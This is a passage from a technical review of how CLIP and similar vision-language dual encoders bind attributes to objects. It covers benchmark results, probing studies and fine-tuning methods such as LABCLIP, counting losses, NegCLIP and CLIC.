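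A high score on ARO is therefore weak evidence of binding, but CLIP scored low even with hints in the captions. Wu and colleagues also looked at the roughly 15% of cases in which the language models preferred the false caption. CLIP scored 57.9% on them, only slightly below its overall result, so it had barely used the hints. BLIP kept most of its lead, scoring 76.6% with separate embeddings and 88.1% with its joint scorer. The objection weakens claims of improvement more, since NegCLIP's lead over CLIP shrank from 14 points to 4.

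Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same weakness across several benchmarks. Two text-only models, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, beat 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement from COCO photographs. They instructed ChatGPT to write false captions that were sensible and fluent, and people removed any that were true of the picture.

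The last step balanced the remaining hints. Hsieh and colleagues calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption was than the false one, and plotted each pair of captions as a point using those two differences. They divided the plot into small squares and compared each square with its mirror image on the opposite side of zero. They then randomly discarded pairs from the fuller square until both held the same number. After this, the false caption had a given advantage in plausibility or grammar as often as the true one, and the scores of both text-only models fell to between 49% and 50%.

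SugarCrepe has 7,512 examples and scores replaced attributes separately from swapped ones:

| Model | Training pairs | Attribute replaced | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 80.1% | 64.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 79.2% | 62.3% |
| LAION ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion | 88.1% | 74.9% |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| People | | 99% | 100% |

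Binding remained weak after the correction. The original CLIP models scored between 62% and 68% on swapped attributes, close to ARO's 62%, and the best of all 17 models scored 25 points below people.

More training data also seems to help with recognising attributes before it helps with binding them. Hsieh and colleagues tested CLIP models trained on 13 million, 128 million and 1 billion pairs from the DataComp dataset. As the data grew, accuracy rose from 57% to 70% to 80% on replaced attributes, but only from 50% to 57% to 58% on swapped ones. The largest model also cut its pictures into smaller patches, so data was not the only difference.

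Some SugarCrepe items can be solved from caption length alone. Their false captions add an object or attribute to the true caption, which makes them longer, and *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that choosing the shorter caption is correct for nearly all of them. This doesn't affect the replaced and swapped attributes in the table, but it makes overall SugarCrepe scores less informative.

### Current encoders

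*CompoSET* (2026) gives results for three sizes of SigLIP 2. The ColorSwap and Winoground figures are group scores:

| Model | ColorSwap | Winoground | SugarCrepe, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.7% | 7.5% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 34.7% | 10.8% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 44.3% | 14.0% | 83.3% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M/14 | 39.7% | 15.2% | 84.3% |

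CLIP scores near chance on swapped colours, but the best dual encoders now do better. SigLIP 2 scores well above chance, though it still fails more than half of ColorSwap's examples. Most of the gain was already there in the first SigLIP, whose L/16 version has a confidence interval of 37% to 48% on ColorSwap. Newer and larger models don't always show this gain. Meta's MetaCLIP 2 H/14 has an interval of 16.5% to 25.6%, so its true score may be no better than guessing.

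The overall SugarCrepe scores are much higher, but swaps make up only 12% of the examples, so a model that guessed on every swap and got everything else right would score 94%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports the categories separately for the first SigLIP's B/16 version, which chose the true caption in 84.1% of the replacement cases and 65.8% of the swap cases. The original CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 80.8% and 63.3%. SigLIP's large lead on ColorSwap shrinks to two or three points here. SugarCrepe's swaps exchange objects as well as attributes, and its photographs are probably more cluttered than generated pictures of two coloured things.

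## What can still be read out of the embeddings

CLIP can fail a test with swapped colours for two reasons. Its image and text vectors may lack information about which object has which colour, or both may contain it in forms that the dot product can't match. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by testing each encoder on its own.

Koishigarina and colleagues used three sets of rendered scenes with two objects each. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has 32 kinds of animal, but the one on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so an animal's position narrows its colour or texture to two options. They built PUG:SPARE to remove that clue. It has 12 kinds of animal in eight colours, and any colour can appear on either side.

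### One classifier for each object

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings to test what information they hold. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe for each object and each encoder. The image probe for cubes takes the vector $u$ of a scene containing a cube and computes a score $w_c\cdot u+b_c$ for each colour $c$, with weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ learned in training. It predicts the colour with the highest score.

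| Scenes | Right caption over swapped one | Colour from image vector | Colour from text vector | Guessing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12.5% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12.5% |

These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14. The smaller ViT-B/32 did nearly as well, with 90% to 97% from images and 98% to 99% from text.

A pure bag of concepts is a better baseline for the probe than guessing among all the colours. It would record that red and blue are present but not which one belongs to the cube, so the probe would be right half the time on PUG:SPARE. On CLEVR, the probe would be right about 56% of the time, because both objects have the same colour in one combination out of eight. The probe does far better than this with CLIP's vectors, so they do record which colour belongs to which object.

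The test scenes were new pairs of coloured objects that had each already appeared in training. For example, a probe trained on "brown cube and blue sphere" might be tested on "brown cube and red cylinder", where it only had to detect the brown cube next to a different object.

### How much an encoder keeps without being taught

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also gave CLIP's encoders random weights and trained them only to list the colours in a CLEVR scene, without linking each colour to an object. Probes on the resulting vectors were right 66% of the time for images and 85% for text, so a high score isn't automatic. But both figures are above the 56% that a pure bag of concepts would allow. The control's training didn't reward the encoders for binding colours to objects, but it didn't force them to discard that information either.

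Even an untrained network keeps some of this information. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* used a stricter probe, which had to rank both objects in a scene above every absent combination of concepts. The probe succeeded for 60% of captions and 71% of images when CLIP's network had random weights, compared with 100% and 96% for the trained model. A network that mixes its inputs in a complicated way leaves traces of how they were combined, which a probe can learn to use.

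### Crowded scenes

As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, accuracy stayed above 80% for text but fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that captions keep objects apart as separate words, while the image encoder has to disentangle overlapping pixels. The task also gets harder with more objects, because a scene of ten objects in three shapes has more than three cubes on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it gives all their colours.

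A visual search test gives stronger evidence about images. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained one red sphere. That sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a record of which concepts are present wouldn't reveal it. Linear classifiers trained on 800 pictures detected the sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. An untrained CLIP network stayed at chance, so the result depends on something CLIP learned. CLIP's match score was also at chance at choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't.

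### One matrix between text and image

If both vectors record the colours, a fixed change to one of them might make the two records comparable. LABCLIP, the method that Koishigarina and colleagues propose, multiplies every text vector by a square matrix $A$ before taking the dot product. The encoders stay frozen. For an image $u$, its caption $v$ and the swapped caption $v'$, the margin becomes

$$u\cdot A(v-v')$$

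In the original CLIP, $A$ is the identity matrix, and the margin is close to zero on average. Training can find an $A$ that rotates and stretches the caption difference $v-v'$ so that it lines up with the difference between the pictures.

Training starts from the identity matrix and uses CLIP's contrastive loss. Each batch contains $B$ images, their $B$ captions and $B$ false captions made by swapping attributes, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for "red cube and blue sphere". On test scenes, LABCLIP chose the right caption 95% of the time on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 94% on PUG:SPARE, compared with 58%, 53% and 50% for the original CLIP.

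The matrix also raised the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes, from between 0.09 and 0.20 to between 0.65 and 0.78. Before it was applied, the two encoders recorded the same pairings along mostly unrelated directions.

The added false captions were hardly necessary for these scenes, since LABCLIP still scored 95%, 97% and 90% without them. Unlike a batch of web images, an ordinary CLEVR batch often contains the swapped scene with its own caption, because CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects.

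A matrix can succeed here without learning a general rule for combining colours with objects. CLEVR has 24 coloured objects and PUG:SPARE has 96, while the vectors have 768 dimensions, enough to align the code for each coloured object separately. Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP on the two-object scenes of Lewis and colleagues, which hold out some coloured objects from training. It scored 1.3% on the held-out objects, far below chance. After they reshuffled the scenes so that every coloured object appeared in training, it scored 94.3%.

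*How can embedding models bind concepts?* offers the explanation that, although scene vectors are roughly sums of object vectors, CLIP seems to build those object vectors differently for each combination of colour and shape. Small networks trained to predict scene vectors from lists of concepts got unfamiliar objects right at most about a fifth of the time.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

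For photographs, Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on COCO or on CC3M, a set of three million web images with captions. The captions have no fixed pattern of attribute and object, so the researchers made false captions by shuffling nouns and adjectives. All the models below use ViT-B/32. The last column gives the share of captions for which the right photograph ranked first.

| Model | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe, added | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped | COCO search |
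|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 73% | 80% | 62% | 30% |
| LABCLIP, COCO, no shuffled captions | 64% | 83% | 83% | 69% | 41% |
| LABCLIP, COCO | 69% | 81% | 82% | 74% | 41% |
| LABCLIP, CC3M | 68% | 83% | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 87% | 85% | 75% | 41% |

LABCLIP comes close to NegCLIP, which retrained the whole model, but much of LABCLIP's gain has little to do with binding. Training on COCO without shuffled captions produces the entire improvement in search and more than half of that on SugarCrepe's swaps. Both SugarCrepe and the search test use COCO photographs, so familiarity with this kind of picture and caption probably helps.

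The largest gain came on ARO's word-order test with COCO captions, where accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. Without shuffled captions in training, accuracy fell to 32%. The false captions in training include phrases like "a dirt with a small road on a red moped", so the matrix may have learned to give garbled text a low score. It could do this without using the picture's content, because all image vectors share a common component. This shortcut would fail on the rendered scenes, where a swapped caption is fluent and true of another picture.

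The improvement in binding didn't carry over to spatial relations. On WhatsUp, LABCLIP scored 31%, the same as CLIP, whether it trained on COCO or CC3M. When the researchers trained LABCLIP's matrix on half of WhatsUp with false spatial captions, it reached 54% on the other half. Kang and colleagues' network for pooled embeddings had stayed at chance, perhaps because it didn't train on half of the test. The pooled vectors evidently contain some spatial information, but the matrix needs examples of each kind of relation to find it.

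The method also reduced accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs, from 56% to 46% with the COCO matrix and to 51% with the CC3M matrix. A search engine could still adopt the method without recomputing its stored image vectors, because only the query changes.

### First-mentioned objects and large objects

The vectors don't represent all objects equally strongly. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) measured this using rendered scenes of two to five objects from 72 everyday categories. Each scene's caption listed its objects, as in "pizza and apple and desk". The researchers compared each list with the captions for single objects and recorded which was most similar. With four objects, an encoder with no preference would match the list to each position 25% of the time. Across seven dual encoders, the first-mentioned object was the closest match 44%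 to 71% of the time.

The image encoders were biased towards large objects. When one of the four objects was larger than the rest, the picture's vector was closest to the vector of that object's own picture in 60% to 87% of cases. The bias was weaker in COCO photographs, at 37% to 44%.

Abbasi and colleagues trace both biases to the size of objects in the image. A large object covers more patches, and they found that the position CLIP takes its image vector from also gives large objects more weight. In a sample of 200,000 web images from LAION, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. The contrastive loss pulls the caption's vector towards an image vector dominated by that object, so the text encoder may learn to give early words more weight.

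The evidence for this account is indirect but fairly consistent. The bias grew as a LAION model went from 2 billion to 10 billion training samples. It also appeared in a model whose text encoder lets every word influence every other, so left-to-right processing alone can't explain it. Two sentence encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last object instead. Training a model on captions with the objects in random order would test the account directly.

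Unequal weights can produce a wrong match even when every object is present in the vectors. Suppose a picture shows a large toaster, a small car and a small hat, with weights of 0.90, 0.31 and 0.31, and the three objects in a caption have weights of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.33 in order of mention. If the vectors for different objects are at right angles to each other, the true caption "a car and a hat and a toaster" has a cosine of 0.70 with the picture, while the false caption "a toaster and a car and a truck" has 0.88. Putting the toaster first in the true caption raises its cosine to 0.98.

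Abbasi and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's CLIP could choose the true caption over a false one for their rendered scenes. It did so 99.6% of the time when the true caption began with the largest object and the false one began with an object absent from the scene. When those two objects came at the end of their captions, accuracy fell to 52.2%. Splitting each caption into single objects and combining their vectors raised accuracy to 88.6%, but this method relies on the captions being plain lists.

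Prompt order also matters in image generators that use CLIP's text encoder. Abbasi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand prompts with four objects each. An object detector found the first-mentioned object in 58% of the images and the fourth in 35%. For the later SD-XL, the figures were 79% and 64%. These generators use the encoder's output for each token and have been through their own training, so the pooled vector's bias may not be the cause.

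### Why the two sets of probes disagree

Abbasi and colleagues also trained classifiers on the frozen vectors, and their results look much worse than those of Koishigarina and colleagues. On four-object captions encoded with CLIP ViT-L/14, their classifiers identified the first object 87% of the time, the second 31%, the third 32% and the fourth 74%.

But the classifiers in Koishigarina and colleagues' study had to identify a named object's colour from at most eight choices, while those in Abbasi and colleagues' study had to identify which of 72 objects filled a given place in the list. "Pizza and apple" and "apple and pizza" describe the same picture, so a good text encoder could give them the same vector. Probes for position could not then tell which object came first, though probes for colour would be unaffected.

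The low scores are about what guessing among the remaining objects would produce. If a vector recorded all four objects and which came first, but not the order of the rest, a classifier would identify each of the other three correctly a third of the time. A score of 31% for the second object is therefore compatible with a vector that records the object but not its position. When the caption contained only two objects, there was little to confuse, and the same model identified the second one 97% of the time.

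The loss is more serious for images. In pictures with one large and one small object, ViT-L/14 identified the large one 99.8% of the time and the small one only 41%. Uncertainty about order can't explain this gap, because the two objects differ in size. Koishigarina and colleagues' scenes don't deliberately make one object dominate, so their probes had an easier task. A small red ball beside a large blue cube might be much harder to read from the embedding.

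A third kind of readout is less successful on the text vectors. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to rebuild whole captions from their pooled embeddings. For captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog", it reproduced 18% exactly with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 24% with ViT-L/14. For captions like "two cats and four dogs", it reproduced none exactly with either model. A text encoder trained specifically for this task allowed exact copies of 93% of the main test captions, so a single vector has enough capacity.

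Exact copying is a strict test, though. The language model learned from ordinary web captions and tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". It also turned "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which counts as a failure even though the number is right. With ViT-B/32, it reproduced captions as simple as "a cat" only 3% of the time. A probe that chooses among eight colours can succeed where this decoder fails, because it has far fewer possible answers and was trained specifically to tell those colours apart.

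### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract information from the embeddings, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use. In CLIP, the match score is the only step after the embeddings, and its near-chance results on swapped captions show that it makes little use of these pairings.

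A linear probe still suits CLIP better than a more flexible one. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) argues that a probe should measure how much information a component of the model could use. CLIP's dot product $u\cdot v$ is also linear, with the caption's vector as its weights. Training can fit a probe's weights to a single question about cubes, while CLIP's weights come from a text encoder that must serve every caption and picture. The probe's accuracy therefore indicates what a better-aligned text encoder might achieve.

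Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of the signal's strength. Suppose swapping two colours moves the image vector by 0.02 in one direction, and nothing else in the rendered scenes moves it in that direction by more than 0.005. A probe could then read the pairing perfectly, but no unit-length caption vector could gain more than 0.02 in cosine similarity from the swap. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found a similar limitation in a language model, where probes were almost perfect at every trained stage, so their accuracy couldn't be used to track how the model's representations changed.

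Rendered scenes make a weak signal easier to read because little else varies. In photographs, changes in lighting, background and camera angle could easily exceed 0.02 along the same direction. Nobody seems to have run the same probes on real photographs, which would have to show every colour on every object in many combinations. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* comes closest, with 625 generated product photographs of objects such as mugs and umbrellas in different patterns. It estimated a vector for each patterned object and added two of them to predict each scene's vector. The prediction was closest to the right scene 54% of the time, compared with 94% for the CLEVR scenes. The 54% is far above the 0.16% expected from guessing, but the objects are harder to separate in realistic pictures.

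Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, also attribute much of the problem to the match score. They kept the encoders frozen but matched regions of the picture with segments of the caption, which greatly improved results on compositional tests. This supports the view that the encoders capture the pairings, but because the method uses more than one vector per picture, it doesn't show that the pooled embedding keeps them in photographs.

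## Experiments that change the training

Probes of CLIP's vectors can't explain why training stored colour pairings in a form that the match score hardly uses. To find that out, researchers have to change the training. Some have trained small dual encoders from scratch on invented scenes, and others have continued CLIP's own training with different captions or a different loss.

### CLIP's vectors for whole objects

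In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh first tested whether they could predict CLIP's vector for a scene from the objects in it. They averaged the vectors of all scenes containing a red cube to get a vector for "red cube", and did the same for every other object. They then predicted each scene's vector by adding the vectors of its two objects. The sums accounted for 78% of the variation among the vectors of CLEVR pictures and 90% among those of captions. With random weights, the text encoder reached only 47%.

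These object vectors can also be used to edit a scene's vector. For example, subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gave a new vector. If the two objects in the scene had nothing in common, the new vector's nearest neighbour among the real CLEVR scenes was almost always the intended one, but the edit succeeded only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or a shape.

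An object's vector contains information specific to its combination of colour and shape, in addition to the colour and shape themselves. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vectors for individual concepts from the picture vectors, the accuracy of probes for single concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%.

To match pictures with captions, both encoders have to produce compatible versions of that remainder. If the vector for a red cube followed from "red" and "cube" by a simple rule, both encoders could learn that rule and produce matching vectors even for combinations absent from training. Without a rule, each encoder has to learn every combination separately, and nothing in training makes their vectors match for new ones.

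Uselis and colleagues tested for such a rule with the small networks that predicted CLIP's scene vectors from lists of concepts. They tried hidden layers of 64 to 4,096 units, trained on up to 90% of the objects, and used the test scenes themselves to select the best result, which favoured the networks. On scenes of unfamiliar objects, the best network got the objects right for only 17% of pictures and 21% of captions, although it got at least 97% of the individual concepts right. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

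This makes a simple rule unlikely but doesn't exclude one. Each set of rendered scenes has fewer than a hundred coloured objects, which may be too few to learn a rule from, even if CLIP follows one.

### Dual encoders that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues then trained their own dual encoders. In their invented world, each object combines properties, such as one of 50 colours and one of 50 shapes, and each scene contains one or two objects. One transformer encodes the scene, and another encodes a query that names either a single property or a whole object. Each transformer produces a vector of 512 numbers, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is the match score, as in CLIP. They trained the encoders for 50,000 steps, with 1,024 scenes in each step.

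The main control was to use only some of the possible objects in training scenes and only the others in test scenes. For each test scene, the model had to score the correct objects higher than objects made by swapping their properties. If the scene contained a red cube and a blue ball, the wrong answers would be a blue cube and a red ball.

When training covered few of the objects, the models did about as well as a bag of concepts. With 400 possible objects, they became accurate on new objects after training on about 50% of the total. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. In the largest world, with 125,000 objects, accuracy rose from below chance at 30% coverage to nearly perfect at 40%.

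The required share fell as the worlds grew, but the number of objects rose from about 200 to as many as 50,000. At the default settings, each of the 50,000 objects appeared about 1,500 times in training. The models saw at most about 1% of the possible pairs, so they can't have succeeded by memorising scenes.

These models are direct evidence against Kang and colleagues' view that no retraining can make a dual encoder bind properties to objects. They compare one vector for the scene with one for the query by cosine similarity, and they recognise both properties and objects.

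To see how the successful models combined properties, Uselis and colleagues fitted several formulas to their scene vectors. The best one, for a red cube followed by a blue ball, was

$$a_{\text{red}}+a_{\text{cube}}+a_{\text{blue}}+a_{\text{ball}}+m_{\text{red}}\odot m_{\text{cube}}\odot m'_{\text{blue}}\odot m'_{\text{ball}}$$

Each $a$ and $m$ is a learned vector, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sum at the front is a bag of concepts, and on its own it failed to identify new objects. The product at the end adds the binding, much as in the outer-product example. The primes mark a separate set of vectors for the second object. Without them, a blue cube and a red ball would give the same product as a red cube and a blue ball, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

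Across about 500 trained models, those that were better at recognising new objects also fitted this formula better. When Uselis and colleagues fitted it to CLIP, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects. A short formula can therefore describe what successful networks do on objects they have never seen, though the correlation doesn't prove that they multiply internally.

The scenes in these experiments were lists of tokens, so the "image" encoder never had to find an object in a picture. Uselis and colleagues repeated the work with pictures of squares that had a fill colour and a border colour. Some pictures had added noise and overlapping squares. The successful models again followed a simple multiplicative rule.

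### Where the invented scenes differ from the web

Seeing too few combinations of colour and object is unlikely to be the whole explanation for CLIP's failure, although it is the simplest one this result suggests. Ten colours and a thousand kinds of object make 10,000 combinations, and 400 million web captions very probably include at least 40% of them, or 4,000.

Unlike CLIP's training, Uselis and colleagues' training also added hard negatives to the queries. These wrong answers included objects with one property changed and objects made by swapping properties within a scene, so every batch rewarded the models for recording which properties belonged together. There is no comparison run without the hard negatives, so the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the scenes.

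The text encoder's task was also easier than in CLIP. Each query named only one object, so the encoder never had to keep two coloured objects distinct in a single vector. Every property of each scene was also specified, whereas web captions usually mention only a few of the things in a photograph.

### Teaching CLIP to count

A fine-tuning experiment on counting comes closer to separating the effect of the captions from that of the loss. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues suggested several reasons why CLIP counts badly. People can recognise up to about four objects at a glance, and captions for images of more than five objects usually say "a group of" or "many". Numbers in captions often refer to something else, such as an age, a time or a phone model. And CLIP's loss seldom requires the model to use the count to identify the right caption.

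Paiss and colleagues first collected pictures whose captions contained a number word from "two" to "ten", then ran an object detector on each picture. They kept a pair only if the number in the caption matched the detector's count for the most common object. The resulting set had about a thousand times as many examples of "two" as of "ten", so a model trained on it could lower its loss by giving common numbers higher scores whatever the picture showed. They therefore limited each number from two to six to about 37,000 examples and kept every example for seven to ten, from about 7,000 for "seven" down to 1,500 for "ten".

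For each of these captions they made a false copy with a different number, such as "eight dogs" for "five dogs". If $u_k$ is the picture's vector, $v_k$ that of the true caption and $v'_k$ that of the false one, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,u_k\cdot v_k}}{e^{\,u_k\cdot v_k}+e^{\,u_k\cdot v'_k}}$$

The two captions differ only in the number, so nothing else in them can identify the right one. (The published formula has no logit scale. Applied directly to cosines, it would fall only from 0.69 to 0.64 as the margin rose from 0 to 0.1, so the actual code probably includes one.)

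Paiss and colleagues added this loss to CLIP's ordinary loss with equal weight. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, of which 1,024 came from the counting set and the rest from general web data. Over 20,000 steps, the model saw each counting example about a hundred times. An earlier version of *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* reports that a larger share of counting examples made the model overfit. When a quarter of the batch came from the counting set, test accuracy was about six points lower.

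CountBench tests the result on 540 pictures from LAION-400M, 60 for each number from two to ten. People checked every count. For each picture, the model chooses among nine captions that differ only in the number, so guessing is right 11% of the time. The table also includes BASIC-S, another dual encoder.

| Training | CLIP ViT-B/32 | BASIC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| More training on general data | 32.9% | 22.8% |
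| Checked counting captions, ordinary loss | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Unchecked number captions, counting loss | 49.8% | 28.7% |
| Checked counting captions, counting loss | 75.9% | 69.0% |

Compared with more training on general data, checked captions alone added 11 points for CLIP, and the counting loss with unchecked captions added 17. Together they added 43, much more than the sum of the two. This makes sense because the counting loss is useful only when the original number in the caption describes something visible. If the number is an age or a time, changing it produces a false statement that can't be checked against the picture.

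The fine-tuned CLIP's answers were off by 0.49 objects on average, down from 1.53. It also kept its general recognition, naming the object in 64.1% of ImageNet photographs, up from 62.9%. Its accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 45.2% to 37.7%, but fine-tuning on general data alone also lowered it by more than 3 points.

The same filter selected the training pictures and the candidates for CountBench, so the test favours pictures like those the model trained on. Many of the pictures with higher numbers are simple arrangements of flat icons or products. Some captions may also let a model get the number right without counting. For example, it could match the caption "The seven moai at Ahu Akivi" by associating those Easter Island statues with the word "seven".

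*CountCLIP* (2024), a small replication, supports the general approach. It used a modified loss and about 640 times less data, and still improved on the original CLIP. It also found that about 30 of the 540 CountBench pictures were no longer available.

### False captions for colours and word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a similar idea for colours and word order. Their model, NegCLIP, is CLIP fine-tuned on COCO with false captions made by exchanging words or phrases of the same kind, such as two nouns or two adjectives. They also added similar photographs to each batch. As Peleg and colleagues describe it, NegCLIP puts these false captions into the denominator of CLIP's own image-to-text loss:

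$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v_j}+\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,u_i\cdot v'_j}}$$

Here $v'_j$ is the vector of the false version of caption $j$. The formula works as before, but the wrong answers for each picture now include a caption nearly identical to its own.

Later methods varied the false captions and how the loss used them. SVLC replaces single words using lookup tables or a language model. DAC adds longer, machine-written descriptions of the picture. Like the counting loss, both use a separate term to compare each true caption with its own false copy, so the other captions in the batch don't outweigh this comparison. TripletCLIP also generates a picture for each false caption.

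On the standard tests, these methods seemed to fix much of the problem. On SugarCrepe's swap tests, for example, the main version of DAC scored close to NegCLIP, about 12 points above the original CLIP.

### Rejecting every edit

A model can get such scores without learning which edits make a caption false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* that every edited caption in this kind of training is false. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise edited text and give it a low score, even if the edit leaves the caption true.

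One test photograph shows brown grass. CLIP gives it a cosine similarity of 0.236 with "brown grass" and 0.240 with "blue grass", so the wrong colour scores higher. A model fine-tuned on hard negatives ranks the two correctly, with 0.152 for "brown grass" and 0.143 for "blue grass". But it gives "chestnut grass" only 0.134, lower than "blue grass", although chestnut is a shade of brown.

To measure how often this happens, Kamath and colleagues wrote a harmless edit for each of 56,191 existing test cases. About half replace a word with a near synonym, such as "near" for "next to", and the rest reverse the order of two described objects, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open door and the crouched cat". The usual test requires the original caption to score higher than the false one, while the stricter test requires both the original and the harmless edit to do so.

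| Model | Replaced, usual test | Replaced, stricter test | Swapped, usual test | Swapped, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

An extra condition can only lower the score, so a drop between the two tests proves little by itself. Each model's lead over CLIP is more informative. On replaced words, DAC-LLM's lead shrinks from 26 points to 2 and SVLC falls behind CLIP, so the objection is very strong for these two methods. On swaps, most of the improvement remains. NegCLIP's lead shrinks from about 10 points to 7, and SVLC's is still 12. These models seem to have learned something about which attribute belongs to which object.

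Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model ranks the false caption between the two true ones. They write that this inconsistency is higher after fine-tuning in almost all cases, but in their results it rose in 10 of 14 comparisons for the earlier methods, and NegCLIP was slightly more consistent than CLIP on replaced words.

With the original CLIP, the true caption has a mean cosine of 0.234, the false one 0.226 and the harmless edit 0.229. With DAC-LLM, these fall to 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131. The margin between the true caption and the false one is about three times as large, but the harmless edit now scores below the false one. Because scores are lower overall, anyone who filters web data with a fixed cut-off, such as LAION's 0.28, would have to choose a new one for each fine-tuned model.

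### Adding harmless edits to the training

Kamath and colleagues added harmless edits to the training data. They used a language model to write one for each of 591,753 COCO captions, then fine-tuned CLIP on the original captions, the harmless edits and the false captions together. Compared with training on the false captions alone, accuracy on the stricter test rose from 55.7% to 58.0% for replaced words and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swaps. Inconsistent rankings fell from 21.0% to 16.9% for replaced words and from 25.1% to 22.9% for swaps.

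These gains were small and didn't carry over from one kind of edit to the other. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on replaced words, and one trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on swaps. A model trained on harmless edits without any false captions instead learned to treat edits as harmless.

Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, gives the model a wider range of true captions. It joins two unrelated photographs side by side and combines their captions. If one caption is "A brown dog sleeps on a sofa" and the other is "A white boat lies in a harbour", the combined caption is true with the sentences in either order. Swapping "brown" and "white" makes it false but keeps exactly the same words, so a model that treats a caption as a bag of concepts can't distinguish the false caption from the true ones.

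Each joined picture has four true captions. Two of them contain the same sentences in opposite orders, and others add sentences from longer descriptions. The loss compares each true caption with the false one, and an extra term pulls together the vectors of the two captions that differ only in order. Every second step is ordinary CLIP training on single photographs. Peleg and colleagues update only the text encoder, which worked better than updating the image encoder as well. LABCLIP also improved matching without changing the image vectors.

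CLIC was tested on SugarCrepe++, a version of SugarCrepe that adds a second true caption with different wording. Both true captions must score higher than the false one, so guessing is right 33.3% of the time. All the models below are fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32. CLIC appears twice, once trained on COCO and once on RedCaps, a collection of web images.

| Model | SugarCrepe, swapped | SugarCrepe++, swapped | SugarCrepe++, replaced | ImageNet |
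|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.7% | 45.7% | 69.5% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 76.5% | 56.4% | 70.5% | 60.9% |
| SVLC, lookup tables | 68.8% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| TripletCLIP | 69.6% | 43.4% | 73.5% | 54.8% |
| CLIC, COCO | 69.3% | 52.9% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| CLIC, RedCaps | 72.6% | 61.5% | 76.0% | 62.3% |

DAC-LLM's score on swapped captions falls to chance when a reworded version of the correct caption must also outscore the swapped one. NegCLIP keeps a clear lead over CLIP, as it did in the tests by Kamath and colleagues. CLIC trained on RedCaps does best on SugarCrepe++, although NegCLIP beats it on the original SugarCrepe.

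Peleg and colleagues also added CLIC's parts one at a time. Training on joined pictures with one true and one false caption improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Scores on SugarCrepe++ rose when they added more true captions and the term for sentence order. This is good evidence that false captions alone mostly teach a model to detect changes in wording.

CLIC's text vectors still perform poorly when compared only with each other. In a test that requires two true captions to be closer to each other than to the false one, CLIC trained on RedCaps scored 23.1% on swaps, slightly below the original CLIP's 25.9%. But its match scores with pictures improved, which is possible because captions with close vectors can still rank correctly.

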